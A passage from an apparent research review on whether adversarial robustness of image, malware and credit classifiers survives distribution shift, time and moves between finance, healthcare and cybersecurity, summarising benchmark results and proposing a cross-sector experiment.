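| OfficeHome | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |

With ordinary training, robust accuracy was below 2% everywhere, and on Camelyon17 it was below 1% at both the source hospitals and the unseen one. Adversarial training therefore greatly improved robust accuracy at a hospital that had supplied no data. It lowered clean accuracy there by only about two points, from 93.6% with ordinary training.

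Robust accuracy fell by similar amounts on Camelyon17 and PACS, 22 and 19 points, but for different reasons. Of every 1,000 tissue images from the source hospitals, the network classified 953 correctly, and 833 of those stayed correct under attack. Of every 1,000 from the unseen hospital, it classified 914 correctly, and 610 stayed correct under attack. If the same share had stayed correct as at the source hospitals, the number would have been 799. Lower clean accuracy therefore explains only about 34 of the 223 additional errors under attack, and weaker resistance among correctly classified images explains the other 189. On PACS, the same calculation attributes about 144 of the 193 additional errors to lower clean accuracy. The network often failed to recognize a sketch or painting even without an attack, but its correct answers were almost as hard to change as on the source domains.

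One explanation for the result on Camelyon17 is that images from an unfamiliar hospital may lie closer to the boundary between the model's two answers. Differences in how laboratories stain tissue, for example, could move many images toward that boundary. The model would still classify them correctly, but a smaller alteration would change its answer. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would see it fall by four points and could miss a drop in robustness more than five times as large.

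If half of the images show a tumor, the 61% is only 11 points better than a model that answers "tumor" every time, whose answers no attack could change. At the source hospitals, the network's advantage over that model was 33 points. The ordinary network scored far below that model under attack. Robust accuracy also varied more between training runs at the unseen hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points compared with 1.8 at the source hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that clean accuracy varied more between training runs when the data changed.

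Adversarial training failed almost completely on TerraIncognita. Even without an attack, the adversarially trained network identified only 27.5% of the animals at an unseen place, compared with 44.1% for the ordinary network, and only about one in seven of its correct answers stayed correct under attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen domain in all five datasets. This is consistent with the gains Salman and colleagues found, because they refitted at least the last layer to the target. Their gains therefore give a developer who can't refit the network no reason to expect better clean accuracy.

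Alhamoud and colleagues also tried TRADES, a method of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its altered version. It gave higher robust accuracy than the simpler method on both the source and unseen domains of all five datasets. On Camelyon17, it reached 85.9% at the source hospitals and 67.6% at the unseen one. The relation between source and unseen robustness was less consistent when they doubled the limit to 4 levels. On OfficeHome, TRADES was then slightly less robust than the simpler method on the source domains and slightly more robust on the unseen one, but these small differences could be due to chance. On PACS, the larger limit reduced the simpler method's robust accuracy on the unseen domain from 57% to 45%. They report no results for Camelyon17 at the larger limit.

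### Certified robustness

High robust accuracy shows only that the attacks in the test failed, and a stronger attack might succeed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that altering a given image by no more than a stated distance cannot change the model's answer.

Randomized smoothing provides such a guarantee for almost any classifier. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer, no alteration smaller than

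$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The guarantee works because a small alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance R is 1.16 if 99% of the copies agree, 0.64 if 90% do and 0.13 if 60% do.

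The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel color image by 2/255 gives a distance of 3.0. Even the certificate for 99% agreement would therefore not cover every alteration allowed in the AutoAttack test, so certified and robust accuracy are not directly comparable.

Unlike the conformal guarantee described earlier, a certificate remains valid after distribution shift because it applies to one particular image, whatever hospital that image comes from. It has a small chance of error because the developer can run only a finite number of noisy copies. Alhamoud and colleagues ran 100,000 per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. After a shift, the noisy copies of an image may agree less often, which shortens the certified distance. The certified answer may also be wrong.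 A hospital can measure certified distances on its own scans without knowing any diagnoses, but it needs diagnoses to find wrong answers.

On PACS, the average certified distance for pixel changes was only about 6% shorter on unseen domains than on the source domains. On Camelyon17, Alhamoud and colleagues report a drop four times as large in certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified distance of at least a given length. That drop would be about 24% if both figures use the same measure. In the attack results, correct answers also lost more of their resistance on Camelyon17 than on PACS. Because two such different methods agree, a quirk of one attack is unlikely to explain the difference.

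A further experiment on PACS suggests that smoothing carries over to unseen domains because the tolerance for noise that a network learns in training largely carries over too. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a network trained without noisy images correctly classified 24% of images from the source domains and 21% of those from unseen domains. Training on noisy images from the source domains raised these figures to 86% and 69%.

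The researchers extended the method to rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Certified robustness to rotation barely fell at the unseen hospital, but this is probably weak evidence about other kinds of medical image. Camelyon17 images are small patches of tissue that look much the same in any orientation, whereas an upside-down chest X-ray looks very different from an upright one.

Alhamoud and colleagues found that FID, a common measure of the distance between two sets of images based on a neural network's features, did not predict how much robustness models lost on new images. Photographs were the PACS domain furthest from the other three by this measure, but certified robustness to shifts and changes of scale was higher on photographs than on the source domains. One possible reason is that pre-training on ImageNet had already exposed the networks to many photographs.

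### Does source robustness predict target robustness?

Alhamoud and colleagues compared only a few training methods. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These versions include new photographs of the same classes, artistic pictures, and 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels. Each model had trained on a single source dataset, as is usual in research on adversarial training.

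On the changed images, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained with a limit on each pixel, 20 points for those trained with a limit on total distance, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Lower clean accuracy explained only part of the drop, as on Camelyon17. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, 76% of correct answers stayed correct under attack on the original images, compared with 58% on the changed ones.

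For most kinds of change, a straight line predicted a model's robust accuracy on the changed images from its robust accuracy on the original ones, and explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Two CIFAR-10 models, one near the bottom of the ranking and one at the top, show roughly how steep the line is. The weaker had a robust accuracy of 43.3% on the original images and 25.3% on the changed ones, and the stronger had 70.7% and 44.4%. The slope between them is

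$$\frac{44.4-25.3}{70.7-43.3}\approx 0.7$$

so each extra point of robustness on the original images came with about 0.7 points on the changed ones. The same calculation for two ImageNet models gives about 0.5. For ImageNet pictures with added fog, Li and colleagues report a slope of only about 0.1.

They describe this as diminishing returns because the most robust models lost the most points. But the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 models kept 63% of its robust accuracy, compared with 58% for the weaker one. When the slope of the line is below 1, a more robust model can lose more points even if it keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy.

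Extending the lines to perfect robust accuracy on the original images gives a predicted ceiling on robust accuracy for the changed images of 66% and 71% for the two groups of CIFAR-10 models and 43% for ImageNet. These ceilings are rough because the best model in the first CIFAR-10 group reaches only 71% robust accuracy on the original images and the best ImageNet model only 60%, and the lines may not stay straight beyond those points. The newest published methods in the comparison date from 2023, and later ones may not follow the same lines.

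The line is less useful for choosing among the best models. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker models from the analysis, the relation became considerably looser for several changes, including noise, fog and contrast. They had trained most of the 706 models themselves with a few similar methods, while the published models had more varied designs and were usually better. One published model lost 46 points of robust accuracy under random noise, compared with an average of 9. Three other versions of the same method did not have this problem, so a developer could not have predicted it from the method alone. Models trained with certain automated techniques for varying the training images also failed repeatedly under noise.

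Most attempts to raise robustness on the changed images worked mainly by raising it on the original images too. For one large network, adding synthetic training images increased robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on the changed ones. Such gains are valuable, but the increase on the changed images was less than half a point larger than the line relating the two accuracies would predict.

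Methods designed for natural shift did not help against attacks. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, had a clean accuracy of 83.5% on the changed images, higher than any of the leading robust models listed, but its robust accuracy was 0.5%. Combining adversarial training with a method that treats different attacks as separate domains gave a robust accuracy of 26.2%, lower than the 30.2% from ordinary adversarial training of a network of the same design. A model that stays accurate on scans from a new scanner may therefore have no protection against deliberate changes to its scans.

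Li and colleagues also found that an operator may not need labels to estimate the loss of robustness. For two of the changes, new photographs and one kind of noise, they measured how often pairs of robust models gave the same answer to attacked images. Agreement on the original images predicted agreement on the changed ones almost perfectly. A hospital with several robust models could in principle use this relation to estimate their robust accuracy on its own scans before it has any diagnoses. But the researchers tested it only on CIFAR-10, and it may fail for changes where robustness does not follow the line.

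### Unfamiliar attacks

An attacker may also use a kind of alteration that the developer never trained against. Li and colleagues tested this on the original images, so that only the attack differed. Some attacks allowed larger changes or measured the size of the change differently. Others bent the image slightly, shifted its colors or limited the change by an estimate of how different the result would look to a person.

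Robustness to attacks under one limit on pixel changes predicted robustness under another such limit well, but was a poor predictor for most other kinds of attack. For CIFAR-10 models trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, robustness to attacks within that limit had almost no relation to robustness against attacks that bend the image. The most robust of these models kept 70.7% accuracy under the attack it had trained against, but averaged 35.8% under the six unfamiliar ones.

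Two methods did much better. A model trained with hypersphere embedding, which fixes the length of the network's features and weights, ranked 70th under the familiar attack with 53.8%, but averaged 46.2% under the unfamiliar ones. Adaptive smoothing, which blends a robust network with a more accurate one, scored 69.5% under the familiar attack and averaged 46.7% under the unfamiliar ones. These results still need to be tested with attacks designed for the two methods, because a standard attack can fail against an unusual design that a tailored one would defeat.

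## Does robustness last over time, and has it been carried between finance, healthcare and cybersecurity?

Most studies of robustness train and attack a model on data from the same period. TabularBench, for example, split its loan data at random. Nearly all the evidence on how robustness changes over later months and years comes from malware detectors.

### Android detectors from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) attacked detectors trained on KronoDroid, the dataset of Android apps that Sabbah and colleagues also used. The detectors included seven kinds of model: random forests, boosted trees, a nearest-neighbor classifier and four kinds of neural network. Each used either static features, such as permissions, or dynamic features, which count an app's requests to the operating system.

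The researchers trained and tested the models in three ways. In the same-year tests, they used apps from a single year for both training and testing. In the cross-year tests, they trained a model on one year's apps and tested it on later ones without updating it. With cumulative retraining, they trained a model on all apps up to a given year and tested it on later ones.

The researchers built the attacks by fitting a logistic regression to the same training data and looking for small changes to an app's features that would mislead it. They then tested the seven models on the altered records. Adversarial accuracy, the paper's term for robust accuracy, fell further below its same-year level as the gap between training and test years grew. For static features, the Spearman correlation between the gap and this loss was 0.76 on emulator data and 0.69 on data from real phones. For dynamic features,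 it was 0.68 and 0.56, respectively. A correlation of 1 would mean that every longer gap came with a larger loss.

These correlations probably use only 13 points, one for each gap from 0 to 12 years, since a sample of 13 reproduces the published p-values. The longest gaps involve only models trained on the oldest apps, so something peculiar to those training sets could explain part of the pattern.

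A larger problem is that adversarial accuracy also counts ordinary errors, as it did for the tissue images from an unseen hospital. It falls when a detector misclassifies more unaltered apps, even if the attack works no better than before.

This is roughly what happened with dynamic features. In the cross-year tests, the attack overturned only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so ordinary errors must account for nearly all of the 17- to 18-point loss. With static features, the attack overturned about a fifth of correct answers, but the median ratio of its later-year success to its same-year success was almost exactly 1. The paper reports that adversarial accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy in some cases, mainly for models trained on static features from the earliest years.

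The paper concludes that cumulative retraining narrows the loss of robustness without closing it. Its own figures support this only for static features.

| Features | Adversarial accuracy: no updates → retraining | Loss compared with the same year, in points: no updates → retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 49.8% → 56.3% | 10.5 → 3.6 |
| Static, phones | 59.6% → 61.5% | 9.6 → 1.4 |
| Dynamic, emulator | 72.8% → 57.2% | 18.0 → 22.7 |
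| Dynamic, phones | 77.3% → 66.6% | 16.9 → 18.7 |

Even the improvement for static features is smaller than it looks. On phones, the retrained models' loss was about eight points smaller, but their adversarial accuracy was only two points higher. The loss is measured against a separate same-year baseline for each way of training, and that baseline was apparently lower for the retrained models. The attack also overturned 24% of the retrained models' correct answers, compared with 18% for the other models.

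The gain did not come only from more data. When the researchers cut the cumulative training set for phones to the size of one year's set, the loss with static features was still only 3.6 points. Training on the latest three years alone gave a loss of 6.8 points, so older apps seem to have helped.

A second attack, SPSA, provides no useful evidence. After each attack, the researchers rounded the altered features to valid values, such as 0 or 1 for a permission. The rounding erased all of SPSA's changes to static features and between 43% and 97% of its changes to dynamic ones, and the attack turned no correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers never built the altered apps, so some of the records may describe apps that could not run, even though their values are valid.

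All seven kinds of model had standard training, so the study measures how vulnerable such detectors are to attack as they age. It does not test whether robustness from adversarial training lasts.

### Detectors that adapt every month

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, applied adversarial training to AdvDA, a Windows malware detector. AdvDA adapts to drift by training on older labeled files together with a few new ones, and by learning features that do not reveal whether a file is old or new. The older malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, they added 500 labeled files from that month, retrained the detector and tested it on files from the following month. In each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

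AdvDA converts each file into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18, a network first trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers used two attacks. The pixel attack requires full knowledge of the network and changes every pixel slightly, so the resulting image may not correspond to any program. MalGuise is more realistic because it alters the program itself while preserving its behavior, and it requires only the detector's score.

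For each attack, the researchers trained some versions of the detector with only the new files altered and others with both old and new files altered. The table averages results over five months and three alarm thresholds, with false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Adversarial training | Pixel attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Malware detected, no attack |
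|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 70% |
| Pixel changes, new files | 29% | 15% | 68% |
| Pixel changes, old and new files | 3% | 14% | 67% |
| MalGuise changes, new files | 100% | 5% | 70% |
| MalGuise changes, old and new files | 100% | 3% | 31% |

Neither defense helped consistently against the other attack. A company that tested its detector only with the pixel attack could see that attack's success rate fall from 100% to 3% and still be no safer from altered programs.

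Against the pixel attack, robustness learned on older malware carried over to newer malware. Altering the old files as well as the new ones cut the attack's success from 29% to 3%. The old files may have helped simply because there were far more of them. Against MalGuise, altering the old files helped only slightly, and the detector then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Each monthly update also took more than 18 hours, up from about 45 minutes.

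The protection was also specific to the size of change used in training. When the attack could change pixels four times as much, it succeeded 70% of the time at the loosest alarm threshold, even against the version trained on altered old and new files. Training with the larger limit reduced this to 9%, but the detection rate of versions trained that way was 10 to 16 percentage points lower on unaltered malware.

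The choice of detector may matter more than the defense. The MalGuise attack succeeded 13% of the time against the undefended AdvDA, but more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training on photographs and aligning old and new features both make AdvDA insensitive to small local changes, but they report no experiment that separates the two explanations.

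For a fair comparison, they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before any attack, between 54 and 541 files per test. This excludes malware that is harder to detect, so the attacks' true success rates could be higher. The harmless files had no dates, so only the malware drifted. Every test used the month right after an update, so the results don't show how long the robustness would last without another one.

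How well adversarial training protects credit models also depends on the attack. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three kinds of model on Lending Club loans and attacked only features that applicants can change. Training against one gradient-based attack also protected well against other gradient-based attacks, but only weakly against random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection without lowering performance on unaltered loans. The study used cross-validation, so it doesn't show how robust the models would be on later loans.

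### What could move from one sector to another?

A claim that robustness "transfers" from finance to healthcare can mean several things, depending on what moves.

| What moves | What the new sector trains again | Evidence across the three sectors |
|---|---|---|
| A training recipe | the whole model | several studies |
| An architecture | all the weights | several studies |
| A learned representation | the rest of the model | none found |
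| A whole trained model | nothing, or a small part | none found |

Reusing a training recipe or an architecture in a new field does not carry over any learned robustness. TabularBench applied adversarial training to loans, intensive care records and network traffic, but trained each model from scratch on data from a single task, so it tested only whether the recipe works in several fields. Results were mixed even for a single architecture. Adversarial training greatly improved STG on phishing but made it worse on credit.

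Simonetto and colleagues found a similar exception in their 2023 paper on attacks that obey a dataset's rules. On the phishing and credit data, ordinary models were vulnerable to attacks built on other networks. Adversarial training removed this vulnerability in every case but one, the VIME network on credit data. A lender therefore can't assume that a training method will work on its loan data just because it worked on phishing data.

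### Robust features passed from a network to trees

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest example of learned robustness moving between models in finance. Boosted trees have no gradient, so the usual form of adversarial training does not suit them. Kireev and colleagues first train a neural network, then transfer part of what it learned to the trees.

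The method transfers the network's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents one value of a category, such as one email provider or one type of card. The researchers put a price on each change to a record and gave the attacker a fixed budget. They trained the embeddings to withstand the worst changes the attacker could afford. They then merged values with nearly the same embedding and trained the trees on the merged values in the ordinary way.

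The table shows the accuracy of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, first with ordinary inputs and then with the robust embeddings. Half the cases in each dataset were fraudulent.

| Data | Attacker's budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | $10 | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
| Bank account applications | $1 | 74.1% → 68.1% | 49.2% → 67.5% |
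| Simulated card purchases | $100 | 83.1% → 79.6% | 69.9% → 72.5% |

On the first two datasets, the trees became much more robust without adversarial training of their own. A random forest on the transaction data scored 81.0% both with and without the attack. Merging had probably made the values an attacker could swap within budget identical, so swapping them changed nothing. This also explains the lower accuracy on unaltered records, because the trees lose whatever those values revealed about honest customers.

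Merging the robust embeddings was essential. On the account applications, a simpler tree model had a robust accuracy of 48.3% with unmerged robust embeddings and up to 70.9% with merged ones. Merging random embeddings didn't help, so the gain came from what the network had learned about which values belong together.

"Universal" here refers to kinds of model. Kireev and colleagues trained and tested the embeddings on the same dataset each time, so they did not test whether the embeddings transfer to another bank's data or to another sector. An embedding for an email provider can't be used on a hospital record without an email address.

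### Why learned robustness is hard to move

The first obstacle is that the inputs differ. An ordinary network built for a table of loans cannot process a table of patients or programs, because the columns are different. Images, however, all consist of pixels, so Shafahi and colleagues could transfer robust features from one collection of photographs to another.

The rules for valid records also differ between sectors. Attacks that ignore these rules mostly fail, so it is only worth defending against changes that the sector's rules allow. Training a model on altered loan records doesn't expose it to any of the changes that would be valid in network traffic.

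Attackers also differ in what they can alter, and this alone can make learned robustness harmful. A simple case with an exact solution shows how. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers two classes whose features follow bell curves centered on μ and −μ, with covariance matrix Σ. If an attacker can move each record by a limited total distance, the best weights for the features are

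$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the attacker's limit. With no attacker, τ is 0.

Suppose there are two independent features. Feature A averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. B is the better predictor because its two averages are four standard deviations apart, while A's are two apart. The ordinary solution gives B 20 times the weight of A. But an attacker who can move a record by 0.54 can push B from 0.2 to below zero. The robust solution for that limit has τ = 1 and gives A about 2.5 times the weight of B.

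| Correct answers | Ordinary weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| Attacker can change A and B | 0.5% | 69.2% |
| Attacker can change only A | 97.7% | 70.6% |

The second row might describe malware, whose author can change nearly everything. The third might describe lending, if A is stated income and B is a credit bureau's record of past defaults. The robust weights do much better than the ordinary ones in the second row. In the third, they do 27 percentage points worse because they rely too little on the one feature the attacker can't change. The two sectors have the same data in this example, so the reversal is due entirely to the difference in what the attacker can change.

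### Could a shared foundation model change this?

A tabular foundation model removes the first obstacle because it can process tables with different columns without changing its weights. If adversarial pre-training could make those weights robust, every bank and hospital that used the model might benefit without doing its own adversarial training.

Kumano proves that this can work in principle for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models and TabPFN. The model is first trained adversarially on many artificial tasks. It then receives N unaltered labeled examples of a new task and has to classify altered inputs. If the model has enough layers, the gap between its error and the lowest possible error under attack shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A model with ordinary pre-training cannot reach that lowest error, however many tasks and examples it is given.

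The tasks in the proof are far more alike than lending and intensive care are. They share the same μ and Σ and differ only by a rotation of the features. The attacker has the same limit in every task and can move a record in any direction. The proof therefore leaves out the differences in rules and attackers that made the robust weights harmful in the example above. Even in this setting, robustness can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and getting equally close to the lowest possible error takes more labeled examples, which a small hospital may not have.

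Experiments with real foundation models are less encouraging. Djilani and colleagues tried to make TabPFNv2 more robust to attack, separately for credit, phishing and intensive care. Adversarial training of the model's weights, which all users could share, barely helped even on the task it was meant for. It raised sensitivity under attack from 25.2% to 31.2% on phishing and from 30.8% to 31.1% in intensive care. Altering the labeled table worked better, but that robustness depends on a table of loans or patients that another sector can't use.

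*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) uses "robust" in a different sense. Its adversarial training generates synthetic datasets that are especially difficult for the model. This improved normalized AUC by up to 6%, but it doesn't train the model to resist manipulated records.

Sharing a model could spread weaknesses as well. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and boosted trees on two intrusion-detection datasets. It points out that a tabular foundation model's predictions depend partly on the labeled table it is given. An attacker who can corrupt the table can therefore influence the model without changing its weights.

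### The missing experiment

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that trains a model for robustness in finance, healthcare or cybersecurity and then attacks it in another of these fields. Medical or security journals that the searches did not cover could contain such work. The closest results stay within one field. For example, Alhamoud and colleagues tested robustness at a hospital that had supplied no training images. AdvDA uses features learned from photographs to detect malware, but that pre-training was standard rather than designed for robustness, and the pixel attack defeated the undefended detector every time.

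A decisive experiment would start with a foundation model that can read tables from all three sectors. Researchers would adversarially train its weights on loans, using only changes that an applicant could make. They would then give it unaltered labeled records from intensive care or network traffic, and attack it with changes that are valid there. Three measurements on the new task would be necessary, all at the same false positive rate so that a model could not score well by flagging everything:

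- $R_{\text{ordinary}}$, the sensitivity under attack of the same foundation model without adversarial training
- $R_{\text{moved}}$, the sensitivity of the model adversarially trained on loans
- $R_{\text{direct}}$, the sensitivity of the model adversarially trained on the new task itself

The share of the possible gain that carried over would be

$$\frac{R_{\text{moved}}-R_{\text{ordinary}}}{R_{\text{direct}}-R_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

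If the three sensitivities were 20%, 30% and 60%, a quarter of the gain would have carried over. A negative value would mean training on loans had made the model easier to attack in the new sector, as in the two-feature example.

The researchers would also need to move the model to a second lender. If robustness survived that move but not the move to a hospital, the likely cause would be the difference between sectors. If it survived neither, the cause would be the change of dataset itself. They should also include an ordinary model with strong regularization as a control, because Xu and colleagues found that regularization alone can explain gains that seem to come from robustness. Testing each model, without updates, on records from several later years would show whether the robustness lasts, which neither malware study could establish.
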